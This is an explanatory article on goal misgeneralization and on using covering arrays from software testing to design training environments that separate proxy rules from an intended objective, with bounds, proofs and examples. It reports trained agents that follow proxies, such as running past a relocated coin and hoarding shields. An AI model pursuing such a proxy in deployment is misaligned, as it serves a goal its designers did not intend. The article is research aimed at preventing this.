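# Using covering arrays to design training environments that break proxy correlations

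## What is a proxy correlation, and how can the choice of training environments break it?

A proxy correlation is the degree to which two rules agree across the situations in which a machine-learning system trains: the rule the designer wants it to follow, and a different rule that earns the same or nearly the same reward. If the two always agree in training, nothing in training favours the intended rule, and the system may learn the other one. Designers can break the correlation by adding situations in which the two rules lead to different choices. There are usually far too many candidate situations to use them all, which is why covering arrays are of interest. These are short tables, used in software testing, in which every combination of settings of any few features appears at least once.

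### Rewards, proxies and goal misgeneralization

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a numerical reward for its actions. Training adjusts the agent to increase its average reward. The training distribution is the set of environments the agent trains in, together with how often each one appears. The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, and a proxy is a different rule that earns the same or nearly the same reward in the training environments.

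*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a proxy and continues to pursue it competently in new conditions. One agent, trained on game levels where a coin was always at the end, ran skilfully to the end and ignored the coin when it was placed elsewhere. In an ordinary failure to generalize, by contrast, the agent stops doing anything sensible. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training environments varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not later. Even then, an agent may learn the intended objective. They expect it to learn the proxy instead when the proxy is easier to learn, for instance because it relies on simpler features.

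This can happen even when the reward is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the goal that a developer or user gives the system only roughly matches what they want. A wrong reward stays wrong in every new environment, so choosing better environments remedies only misgeneralization.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition beyond reinforcement learning. Two versions of a model may both do well on the training data but behave differently later. Which one training produces depends on chance and on the model's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others. One of the paper's examples uses a language model and no reward. The researchers prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions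 such as x + y − 3. Every sample contained exactly two unknowns, whose values the model had to ask for, so asking something first always went together with answering correctly. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before it answered.

Language models also learn from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These examples take the place of environments. Suppose every request the model ought to refuse in such a set is also rude. "Refuse rude requests" then fits the set as well as the intended rule does. Researchers in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, use the terms "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" for such cases. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a spurious correlation can be perfect, with a coefficient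 of one, so the strength of a correlation in the data doesn't show whether it is spurious.

Adding variety to the training environments does not necessarily break a proxy correlation. In procedural generation, a program builds each environment from random choices and can easily produce thousands of them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used this method to keep training levels separate from test levels, and found that agents overfit to the training levels even when there were surprisingly many. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on procedurally generated games, from a suite designed to produce robust generalization, and the agents still learned proxies. The generator varied many features of each level but did not change the relation between the proxy and the reward.

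### The two-box task

In a toy example, an agent faces two boxes, A and B. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the box with a star on it and 0 for choosing the other. Ten factors describe the scene, each with the value A or B. The first factor is which box has the star. The other nine are which box is red, which is larger, which is nearer, and so on. A configuration is a choice of value for each factor.

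Suppose the starred box was red in every training configuration. "Choose the red box" then earns full reward, just as "choose the starred box" does, and further training on the same configurations cannot distinguish the two rules. Adding a configuration with the star on box A and the red paint on box B does distinguish them, because choosing the starred box earns 1 and choosing the red box earns 0. This is a separating configuration, meaning one in which following the proxy and pursuing the intended objective lead to different choices.

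The research literature has close equivalents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a game level non-distinguishing if every policy (a complete rule of behaviour) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never provides a training signal against the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two objectives that have the same optimal policies on every training environment but call for very different behaviour in some other environment. It proves that training may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective, if all that training guarantees is a capable agent that acts optimally on the training environments.

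One suspected cue is easy to deal with. The trouble is that there are nine, and that a proxy can combine several. Imagine a designer who suspects colour, size and distance, and who sets each of them against the star in turn:

| Configuration | Star | Red | Larger | Nearer | Box with at least two of the three cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | A | A | A | B | A |

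"Choose the red box" fails in configuration 1, "choose the larger box" fails in configuration 2, and "choose the nearer box" fails in configuration 3. But "choose the box that has at least two of the three cues" earns full reward in every configuration. Adding the mirror images, with A and B exchanged, doesn't change any of these results.

Repeating any configuration with only the star moved to the other box breaks this particular proxy. A rule that ignores the star picks the same box both times, so it must be wrong once, however many cues it combines. These two configurations are therefore enough to separate every such rule from the intended one.

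However, to build such a pair, the designer has to know that the star is what matters and be able to move it on its own, which is simple for a star on a box but much harder for an objective like "be helpful". The pair can also miss rules that follow the star most of the time. For example, the rule "choose the starred box, unless the other box is red, larger and nearer" departs from the intended one in only 128 of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible configurations. The pair includes one of those 128 only if the same box is red, larger and nearer.

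For any configuration that training leaves out, there is a rule that follows the star in every other configuration but not in that one. Ruling out every possible proxy therefore takes all 1,024 configurations, and with twenty factors it would take more than a million. A shorter list can work only if the proxies worth worrying about each involve few factors. Software testers make the same assumption when they use covering arrays. The number of configurations needed depends on how far that assumption holds and on what the configurations are meant to achieve.

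### Enough for what?

Published figures for the number of training environments needed differ enormously. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cites a finding that agents trained with standard methods need many thousands of environments before they generalize to new ones. In the more restricted setting that the paper studies, two or three environments can be enough to identify the correct causal structure. These figures are compatible because identifying a causal structure from data is a different task from getting a standard learner to generalize.

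The least demanding requirement is separation, which means including at least one separating configuration for each proxy on the designer's list. For example, 100 training configurations for the two-box task achieve separation for colour if the star is on the red box in 99 of them and on the other box in one. A designer can verify separation before training by reading the list of configurations. Separation also naturally suits a covering array, which guarantees that each combination appears at least once but not how often.

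Zero correlation requires balance across the whole set of configurations, whereas separation needed only a single row. In the same 100 configurations, "choose the red box" is still right 99% of the time. If the star and the red paint each fall on A half the time and on B half the time, their correlation is 2p − 1, where p is the share of configurations in which they coincide. With p = 0.99, the correlation is 0.98. It reaches zero only when p is one half, so that colour predicts the star no better than a coin toss. A designer can check this condition from the list as well.

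The designer wants a learner that drops the proxy, but inspecting the list cannot show whether the trained system has done so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one reason why separation may not be enough. Real training stops near the maximum reward, say within a margin ε. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, then some policy within that margin follows the proxy optimally after deployment and does badly on the true goal. In the 100 configurations above, an agent that always chooses red averages 0.99, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the maximum could produce this agent. The theorem establishes only that this outcome is possible; its likelihood depends on inductive biases, which the theorem does not model.

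In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent followed a proxy even though its training contained evidence against it. The agent moved around a grid, where it gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields gave protection but no points. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was mostly sensible. When the researchers tested the agent on episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Its training rewards had contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, because it had earned points for apples and never directly for shields. It had learned the proxy only partly, and its behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and the intended rule. Another agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps, did experience periods without monsters, and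 it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

Researchers cannot yet predict from a training set which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem by testing agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Existing work and the proposal

Goal misgeneralization is an established subject with its own definitions, theorems and experiments, and covering arrays are well established in combinatorics and software testing. Using covering arrays to choose training environments that separate proxies from an intended objective is a proposal, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published work that tries it. The proposal depends on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state for their own method, that the designer can train on configurations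 that separate the proxy from the objective and that the reward is reliable on those configurations. Their method finds such configurations without a list of factors, by letting an adversary pick the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward.

Covering arrays have been used for reinforcement-learning environments, but to increase diversity rather than to break proxy correlations. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 training environments for agents that carry out long computing tasks. They label each environment on 19 axes, including subdomain, scale and the class of data corruption that the agent must repair. For any two axes, every valid pair of values must occur in at least one environment, and they extend the collection by choosing the new environment that fills the most missing pairs. Without this requirement, a collection can look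 balanced on each axis while its values appear in only a few fixed combinations. Such combinations can also let a proxy go unnoticed, but Hu and colleagues do not test for proxies. Their experiments compare ways of constructing tasks and shaping rewards, but not collections with and without the array, so they do not show how much the array contributed to the improvement in the trained models. Some of the axes, such as the observed reward band, also describe how runs turned out, so a designer cannot simply set them in advance.

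The closest thing to the proposal in alignment writing is *Coverage-driven alignment*, a blog post from Foretellix, a company that works on verifying autonomous vehicles. It suggests describing alignment training stories by dimensions such as the type of temptation and the role of the agent. A developer might begin by crossing every pair of dimensions while randomizing the rest. The post argues that a constant stream of varied cases is more likely to expose a proxy that diverges from the right behaviour in some situations, provided that the checks capture what people want. The argument is presented as "a methodology import argument, not a result".

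In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) described images of handwritten digits by four factors and recorded which pairs of factor values each data set contained. They trained one classifier on digits rotated by 15 degrees and another on digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees, then tested both on 30,000 images rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The broader training set left 232 test images with at least one unseen pair, against 1,337 for the narrower set. On the images whose pairs had all appeared in training, the broader set gave 85% accuracy and the narrower one 75%. The comparison is loose because the broader set was also a third larger and included one of the test angles. In a further trial, fine-tuning a classifier only on images with unseen pairs brought no improvement at the new angles. Cody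 and colleagues suspect that such images are edge cases, and that training on edge cases alone does not raise average performance.

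## What is a covering array, and how many rows does it need?

A covering array is a table in which each row is a configuration and each column is a factor. In a covering array of strength t, every combination of values for any t columns appears in at least one row. The usual notation is CA(N; t, k, v), where N is the number of rows, k the number of factors and v the number of values each factor can take. The covering array number, CAN(t, k, v), is the smallest N for which such a table exists.

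At strength 1, every value of every factor must appear somewhere. Two rows are enough for the two-box task, one with everything set to A and one with everything set to B. At strength 10, the table must contain all 1,024 configurations. The useful strengths lie in between, and software testers most often use strength 2, which they call pairwise testing. A covering array only has to contain each combination at least once. An orthogonal array must contain every combination equally often, which is a stricter condition, so it never needs fewer rows.

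*Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) traces the idea of covering arrays to the mathematician Rényi, who studied the case of strength 2 with two values, and the name to a 1993 paper by Sloane.

### Six rows for ten factors

The two-box task has ten factors with two values each. Writing 0 for box A and 1 for box B, the following table is a covering array of strength 2:

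| Row | Star | Red | Larger | Nearer | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In row 4, for example, box B has the star and is nearer, while box A is red and larger.

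The first row is all zeros. In the other five rows, each column has three ones, and no two columns have their ones in the same three places. There are C(5, 3) = 10 ways to choose three places out of five, which gives exactly one column for each factor. (C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n.)

Any two columns contain all four combinations. Row 1 gives 0,0. Each column has three ones, so two columns that never had a one in the same row would need six rows. There are only five, so 1,1 must appear. The two columns have the same number of ones, but not all in the same rows, so each has a one somewhere that the other has a zero, which gives 1,0 and 0,1.

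Five rows would not be enough for ten factors, as *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) explains. Each column gives two sets of rows, those where it has a one and those where it has a zero, so ten factors give 20 sets. None of these sets may lie inside another. For instance, if every row with red on B also had the star on B, the combination "red on B, star on A" would never appear. By Sperner's lemma, at most C(N, N/2) subsets of N rows can avoid containing one another, with N/2 rounded down. Six rows therefore allow 20 sets, which is exactly ten factors, and five rows allow 10 sets, or five factors. A finer argument lowers the limit slightly when the number of rows is odd, so five rows in fact handle only four factors.

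Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, solved this case completely around 1970. For t = v = 2, the covering array number is the smallest N that satisfies

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where ⌈N/2⌉ means N/2 rounded up. Six rows handle up to 10 factors, seven up to 15 and eight up to 35, so 20 factors need 8 rows. Ten rows handle up to 126 factors, so 100 factors need 10. Thirteen rows stop at 792 and fourteen reach 1,716, so 1,000 factors need 14. Going from ten factors to a thousand therefore multiplies the configurations in the shortest list by less than two and a half.

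Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give a simple method for an even number of rows. Half the entries in each column are ones, and no two columns are identical or opposite. The array always has strength 2, because if two columns lacked 0,1 or 1,0, their equal numbers of ones would force them to be identical, and if they lacked 0,0 or 1,1, they would be opposites. The six-row table above fits this method, since every column has three zeros and three ones.

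For every other combination of strength above 1 and number of values, mathematicians know the exact minimum number of rows for some values of k but have no formula that covers every k, so they rely on bounds.

### How many random rows would do?

The standard upper bound, named after Stein, Lovász and Johnson, comes from filling the table at random. It is also useful in practice here because a procedural generator that sets every factor independently does the same thing. Sarkar and Colbourn (2018), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, prove the bound as follows.

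Fill a table of N rows at random, with every value equally likely and every entry independent of the others. Now consider one particular combination of t values, such as "star on A, red on B". A given row shows it with probability 1/vᵗ, which is 1/4 in this example. All N rows miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ. There are C(k, t) ways to choose t columns, and each choice has vᵗ combinations, so the average number of missing combinations is

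C(k, t) · vᵗ · (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ.

In any actual table the number of missing combinations is a whole number. If the average is below 1, at least one table must have none missing, and that table is a covering array. Taking logarithms shows that a covering array exists whenever

N > [ln C(k, t) + t ln v] / ln(vᵗ / (vᵗ − 1)).

When k is large, the right-hand side is close to t ln k / ln(vᵗ / (vᵗ − 1)), or roughly t · vᵗ · ln k.

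The two-box task has 45 pairs of factors and 180 combinations. Random rows miss an average of 1.01 combinations with 18 rows and 0.76 with 19. Because the average first falls below 1 at 19 rows, the bound is 19, although only 6 rows are needed. For 20 two-valued factors at strength 3, the bound is 69 rows, while the best array has 18.

The bound shows that a suitable table exists, not that a random draw will produce one. At 19 rows, the average of 0.76 missing combinations guarantees only that a random draw succeeds with a probability of at least about 24%. At 27 rows, the average falls to 0.08, and a random draw contains all 180 combinations with a probability of at least 92%. A generator that set ten two-valued factors independently would therefore probably cover every pair within a few dozen levels. The generators in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues tied the proxy to the reward,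 so no number of levels would have covered every pair.

Random rows become inefficient near the end, when few combinations are still missing and most new rows cover none of them. Sarkar and Colbourn's two-stage method stops the random stage early and then adds one row for each missing combination. For 54 three-valued factors at strength 6, the Stein-Lovász-Johnson bound is 17,236 rows. The two-stage method uses 12,402 random rows and at most 760 more, for a total of at most 13,162. The smallest array known for this case at the time had 17,197 rows. In the two-box task the reduction is small, from 19 rows to 17.

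Another improvement is possible because combinations with no columns in common are independent. The Lovász local lemma applies to unwanted events that each have probability at most p and depend on at most d of the others. If e · p · (d + 1) ≤ 1, where e is about 2.718, there is a positive probability that none of them happens. Godbole, Skipper and Sunley applied the lemma to covering arrays in 1996 and replaced the factor t in the large-k bound with t − 1, which halves the bound for pairs. Francetić and Stevens (2015), in *Asymptotic size of covering arrays*, lowered it further by using only columns in which every value appears equally often, and Sarkar and Colbourn reached the same bound by using symmetries among the values.

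For strength 2, Gargano, Körner and Vaccaro found that CAN(2, k, v) approaches (v/2) · log₂ k as k increases. With two-valued factors, this rate is log₂ k, and the other bounds are looser: random rows give about 4.8 · log₂ k, the local lemma gives 2.4 · log₂ k, and balanced columns give 2 · log₂ k. The approach to the limit is slow. For 1,000 two-valued factors, log₂ k is about 10, but the exact minimum is 14 rows. Francetić and Stevens add that arrays matching this rate are hard to construct, and that a method was known only for two-valued factors. For strengths above 2, the rate itself is unknown.

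### Why strength costs more than factors

Two simple arguments give lower bounds on the number of rows, N. Any t columns must contain all vᵗ combinations of values, and each row contains only one of them, so N is at least vᵗ. The columns must also all be different, because two identical columns never have different values in the same row. Liao and Zhang (2026), in *A Remark on Downlink Massive Random Access*, point out that N rows allow only vᴺ different columns, so N must be at least log k / log v. Together with the upper bounds, this means that N grows in proportion to log k when the strength and number of values are fixed.

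A third argument shows what happens when the strength increases. Take an array of strength t and keep only the rows with the star on A. These rows must still contain every combination of any t − 1 other factors, since otherwise some combination of t factors that includes "star on A" would be missing. The same holds for each of the star's values. Therefore

CAN(t, k, v) ≥ v · CAN(t − 1, k − 1, v).

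A covering array of strength t with k factors needs at least v times as many rows as one of strength t − 1 with k − 1 factors. Applying this repeatedly, starting from the strength-2 result, gives a lower bound of roughly 2ᵗ⁻² · log₂(k − t + 1) rows for two-valued factors when k is large. *An improved Lower Bound for Local Failover in Directed Networks* (2026) uses this bound in a problem about network failures.

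The table below shows the effect for 18 two-valued factors, which have 262,144 possible configurations. The last column applies the Stein-Lovász-Johnson bound.

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Fewest rows possible | Random-row bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 612 | 8 | 23 |
| 3 | 6,528 | 18 | 66 |
| 4 | 48,960 | 36 | 168 |

Hiess and Kampel settled the entries for strengths 3 and 4 only in 2025. An 18-row array of strength 3 for up to 20 factors had been known for decades, but nobody had been able to rule out a 17-row array for 17 or more factors. In a 17-row array for 17 factors, the rows with a zero in a given column must form a strength-2 array for the other 16 factors, which takes at least 8 rows. The same is true of the rows with a one, so every column must contain either 8 or 9 ones. Their computer search used this and similar restrictions, ran for almost 512 days and found no such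 array. For strength 4, the inequality above then requires at least 2 × 18 = 36 rows, and a search by Torres-Jimenez and Rodriguez-Tello had already produced an array of that size.

The ten factors of the two-box task follow the same pattern. According to the table in Lawrence and colleagues' survey, they need 6 rows at strength 2, 12 at strength 3 and 24 at strength 4. For strength 5, the survey gave only a range, from 48 to 56 rows.

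*Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (Kuhn, 2016) gives the number of rows as proportional to vᵗ log k, for k factors with v values each at strength t. A panel of 34 on-off switches has about 17 billion settings, but 33 rows cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 rows do so for any four. Factors with many values need many more rows. Twenty factors with ten values each need at least 10⁴ = 10,000 rows at strength 4. For twenty factors with five values each, a common program for generating covering arrays produces 444 rows at strength 3 and 3,019 at strength 4.

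A designer of training environments can therefore add another suspected cue with few extra rows, but describing each cue more finely takes many more. If distance and size are each divided into ten steps, covering that one pair takes at least 100 rows. With only two values each ("near" and "far", "small" and "large"), four rows could cover it.

### Showing each combination more than once

A covering array of index λ contains every combination at least λ times. Software testers want this when the same test can give different results on different runs. In training, a combination that appears only once may be too rare to influence the learner.

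The simplest way to reach index λ is to stack λ copies of an ordinary array. This does not help a learner that draws configurations at random from the list, because each combination still makes up the same share of the rows. Raising the guaranteed share requires an array of index λ with fewer than λ times as many rows as the ordinary array.

*Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (Calbert and Dougherty, 2022) proved that such arrays exist when k is large. For fixed t and v, the number of rows grows in proportion to log k + λ, so repetition adds to the row count instead of multiplying it. The proof extends the random-row argument by counting a combination as missing if it appears fewer than λ times.

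The paper's example has 2,000 factors with seven values each, at strength 6. The upper bound is 5,964,087 rows for every combination to appear at least once (index 1) and 9,073,425 rows for every combination to appear at least ten times (index 10), which is about 50% more. In a random table of 5,964,087 rows, a typical combination already appears about 50 times. Most of the rows are needed to cover the few combinations that come up rarely by chance, and a moderate number of extra rows brings those to ten appearances. Because both figures are upper bounds, the ratio between the true minimum sizes could be different.

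In that example, the guaranteed share of each combination rises from one row in about 6 million to one in about 900,000. This share can't exceed one in 7⁶ = 117,649, because each row contains only one of the 7⁶ possible combinations for any six columns. For the same reason, an array of index λ needs at least λ · vᵗ rows. In the two-box task at strength 2, index 10 requires at least 40 rows, while stacking ten copies of the six-row array takes 60.

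### Building an array row by row

Finding the smallest array is usually very hard, but simple methods produce reasonably small ones. A greedy method starts with an empty array and keeps adding whichever row covers the most combinations still missing.

Liao and Zhang give a short proof that this works. Each missing combination fixes t entries of a row and leaves the others free, so 1/vᵗ of all possible rows would cover it. The average row therefore covers 1/vᵗ of the missing combinations, and the best row covers at least as many. For pairs of two-valued factors, each step covers at least a quarter of the missing combinations. In their example, which has four two-valued factors and 24 combinations, the array's five rows cover 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3 new combinations.

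The number of missing combinations must be a whole number, so Sarkar and Colbourn tighten the bound by rounding down after each row. For the 180 combinations of the two-box task, their calculation reaches zero missing combinations after 15 rows, compared with 19 for the original bound. A greedy method may well need fewer rows than its guarantee.

Comparing all vᵏ possible rows at each step is impractical when there are many factors. The density algorithm, developed by Bryce and Colbourn, builds each row one entry at a time. For each possible value of the next entry, it calculates how many missing combinations the row would cover on average if the remaining entries were random, and it keeps the value with the highest average. This average never falls as the row fills up, so the finished row covers at least as many missing combinations as a random row would on average. Calbert and Dougherty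 describe a related version for higher indices, which also accounts for the rows still to come.

The algorithm's main drawback is the memory it needs to record which combinations are still missing. With 54 three-valued factors at strength 6, there are 18,828,003,285 combinations to cover. Sarkar and Colbourn's two-stage method only has to count the missing combinations during its random stage. They also describe a method based on the local lemma. It checks the groups of t columns in a fixed order, draws new random entries for the columns of the first group that lacks a required combination, and starts checking again. The expected number of redraws stays manageable even for large tables.

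Row-by-row methods cover most combinations early. Kuhn gives the example of 30 two-valued factors, for which 33 tests cover every combination of three factors but the first 18 cover about 95% of them. A designer who can use only about half the rows of a full array would still cover most combinations, though the missing 5% could include the one that separates a proxy from the intended objective.

### Factors with different numbers of values

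Real factors rarely all have the same number of values. Lawrence and colleagues define covering arrays for this case by requiring any t columns to show every combination of the values those factors can take. The number of rows is then at least the product of the t largest value counts. Colbourn's *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (2004) gives the inequality for strength for such arrays, in which removing a factor with v₁ values divides the lower bound by v₁.

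One of Kuhn's examples uses nine settings of an Android phone. Three of the settings have three values, four have four, and two have five, which gives 172,800 possible configurations.

| Strength | Product of the largest numbers of values | Rows in Kuhn's array | Share of all configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 29 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 100 | 137 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 400 | 625 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
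| 6 | 6,400 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

The arrays are between 1.2 and 1.6 times as long as this minimum, so the factors with the most values largely determine how many rows they need. Merging two values of a factor would lower the minimum if the factor has five values, but not if it has three.

### Different strengths for different factors

A designer may also want stronger coverage for some factors than for others. In a variable-strength covering array, the designer lists the groups of factors whose combinations of values must all appear, and ignores the other groups. *Upper bounds on the sizes of variable strength covering arrays* (Moura, Raaphorst and Stevens, 2019) discusses an example with 15 factors that requires every combination of values for any three factors within a special group of four, but only for pairs of factors elsewhere.

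The number of rows then depends on how the listed groups overlap, and it need not grow with the number of factors. Moura and colleagues consider factors arranged in a circle, where the array has to cover only groups of t neighbouring factors. The number of rows stays below a fixed limit however many factors are in the circle, and in many cases it is exactly vᵗ.

If the designer of the two-box task only needs to combine the star with each cue separately, four rows are enough for any number of cues. The star goes on A, A, B, B, and every cue goes on A, B, A, B. As with the pair of configurations in which only the star moves, the designer has to know in advance that the star is what matters. The cues also always agree with one another in these four rows, whereas the six-row array separates every cue from every other.

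### Results from 2026 and the use of AI

The general bounds appear to have changed little in 2026, and the new results concern special cases. *Strong Colouring of the Qualitative Independence Hypergraph 3-QI(11,2)* (2026) shows that one variable-strength array needs exactly 11 rows, which supports a conjecture about a family of such arrays. Serra and colleagues developed an exact method for pairwise arrays with forbidden combinations, for which no formula like Katona's exists.

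No one seems to have published a new bound found with AI by December 2026. In *Using Reasoning Models to Generate Search Heuristics that Solve Open Instances*, Rosin (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini write 1,000 search programs for each of several kinds of combinatorial table, then tuned and ran the most promising ones. The programs solved open cases for 7 of 16 kinds of table taken from a standard handbook. For covering arrays, they found nothing new and failed to reproduce some known results. Rosin thinks this is because researchers had already spent years improving the search methods for covering arrays, but had given less attention to the tables on which his programs succeeded. o3-mini dates from January 2025, so its failure is weak evidence about what the much stronger models of late 2026 could find.

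## When does a covering array rule out a proxy?

If the intended objective and a proxy together use at most t factors, every covering array of strength t contains a configuration that separates them. The designer only needs to know how many factors the proxy might use, not what the proxy is. This result guarantees only that the array contains such a configuration. Whether a trained system then drops the proxy depends on how the system learns.

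### The guarantee and its proof

We treat the intended objective and the proxy as rules that assign a choice to every configuration. A rule depends on a factor if changing that factor alone can change the choice. Suppose the intended rule depends on s factors and the proxy is a different rule that depends on p factors.

1. Because the rules differ, they make different choices in at least one of all the possible configurations. Call it c.
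2. Together the rules depend on at most s + p factors, or fewer if they have some in common.
3. Changing any other factor affects neither choice. Every configuration that matches c on those s + p factors is therefore also a separating configuration.
4. An array of strength s + p contains every combination of values for any s + p factors, so one of its rows matches c on them.

That row separates the two rules. The argument works for any number of values and choices, and a single array covers every proxy of the given size.

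*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017), a survey of learning theory, contains a shorter version of the argument for yes-or-no functions. The exclusive-or of two such functions is 1 exactly where they disagree, so separating them means finding an input where their exclusive-or is 1. The exclusive-or depends on at most s + p factors and is not always 0, so an array of strength s + p must contain such an input.

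### Proxies in the two-box task

The intended rule in the two-box task depends only on the star, so s = 1. For several proxies, the table gives the strength that the guarantee requires and the fewest rows that a covering array of that strength can have with ten factors.

| Proxy | Factors involved, including the star | Sufficient strength | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the red box | 2 | 2 | 6 |
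| Any rule that uses two cues | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Choose the box that most of three cues point to | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Choose the starred box, unless the other box is red, larger and nearer | 4 | 4 | 24 |

Strength 3 is enough to rule out the majority rule, so strength 4 isn't needed. A strength-3 array always contains a configuration with the star on A and both the red paint and the larger size on B, and there the majority is B wherever the nearer box is. Strength 2 is not enough. The three configurations that defeated each cue separately in the first section, together with their mirror images, form a strength-2 array for the star and the three cues, and the majority rule earns full reward in all six.

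The last proxy in the table does need strength 4. It differs from the intended rule only when the star is on one box and all three cues are on the other, which means that one or three of these four factors have the value B. The eight configurations with an even number of Bs form a strength-3 array, but the proxy earns full reward in all of them.

### A proxy that survives strength 2

A smaller table shows why strength 2 can't guarantee the removal of every two-cue proxy:

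| Red | Larger | Star |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| A | B | B |
| B | A | B |
| B | B | A |

With 0 for A and 1 for B, the rows are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Every pair of columns contains all four combinations, so this is a covering array of strength 2. But the star column is always the exclusive-or of the other two, so an odd rule that uses only those two cues earns full reward in every row: "Choose A if the same box is both red and larger, and otherwise choose B."

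The same construction works for any s and p. The array contains every row of s + p two-valued columns with an even number of Bs. Any s + p − 1 columns show every combination, because the remaining entry can always be chosen to make the number of Bs even. In each row, the number of Bs in the first s columns is odd exactly when the number in the other p columns is odd. A rule that checks whether the first number is odd therefore always agrees with a rule that checks whether the second is. So s + p is the lowest strength that guarantees a row where the two rules disagree, whichever pair of different rules is used.

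A particular array may rule out more proxies than its strength guarantees. Some rule based on a given set of cues survives exactly when the values of those cues determine the star's position throughout the table. To rule this out, a designer looks for two rows where the cues have the same values but the star is on different boxes. The six-row array from the previous section has two such rows for each of the 36 pairs of cues, so it exposes every proxy that uses two cues and ignores the star.

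The six-row array doesn't expose every rule that combines the star with two cues. For example, "Choose the starred box, unless the other box is red and has the fifth cue" earns full reward in all six rows. Ruling out all exceptions of this kind takes exactly 12 rows. For each position of the star and each combination of values for two cues, some rule differs from the intended one only in that case, so the array needs a row that includes it. The rows with the star on A must therefore form a strength-2 array for the nine cues, which takes at least six rows. The same is true of the rows with the star on B, so the total is at least 12. A strength-3 array for ten factors meets all these requirements, and the smallest one has 12 rows.

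### Universal sets and functions of few variables

Learning theorists use covering arrays under another name. *A Semi-Random Construction of Small Covering Arrays* (2017) notes that a covering array of strength t with k two-valued columns corresponds to a "(k,t)-universal" family. Such families help a learner identify a hidden function through membership queries, in which the learner chooses inputs and asks for the function's value on each. A d-junta is a function that depends on at most d of its n yes-or-no inputs.

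Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, studied how many queries a learner needs to identify any d-junta exactly. If the learner fixes all the queries in advance, any two different d-juntas must give different answers to at least one query. A list of configurations would need the same property to work for any objective with at most d factors, not just for one known objective.

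The queries must at least form a covering array of strength d. If a combination of d values is missing from the queries and every answer so far has been 0, the learner can't tell whether the hidden function is 0 everywhere or 1 only on the missing combination. This observation, which Bshouty and Costa credit to Damaschke, gives a lower bound of order 2ᵈ log n on the number of queries.

Strength d is necessary but not sufficient, as the four-row table above shows for d = 2. Strength 2d is sufficient, by the guarantee. Damaschke found the exact condition, which lies between the two. In the simplest case, the two functions depend on separate groups of d inputs:

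1. Draw one point for each combination of values in the first group and one for each combination in the second.
2. Join two points from different groups with a line if some query contains both combinations.
3. Suppose that two functions, one for each group, agree on every query. They must then have the same value at both ends of every line.
4. If the lines connect all the points, both functions have one constant value, so they are the same function.

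When the groups share inputs, the condition must hold for each setting of the shared inputs. In the four-row table, the points for the two cues and for the star fall into two unconnected parts. The surviving proxy gives A for every point in one part and B for every point in the other.

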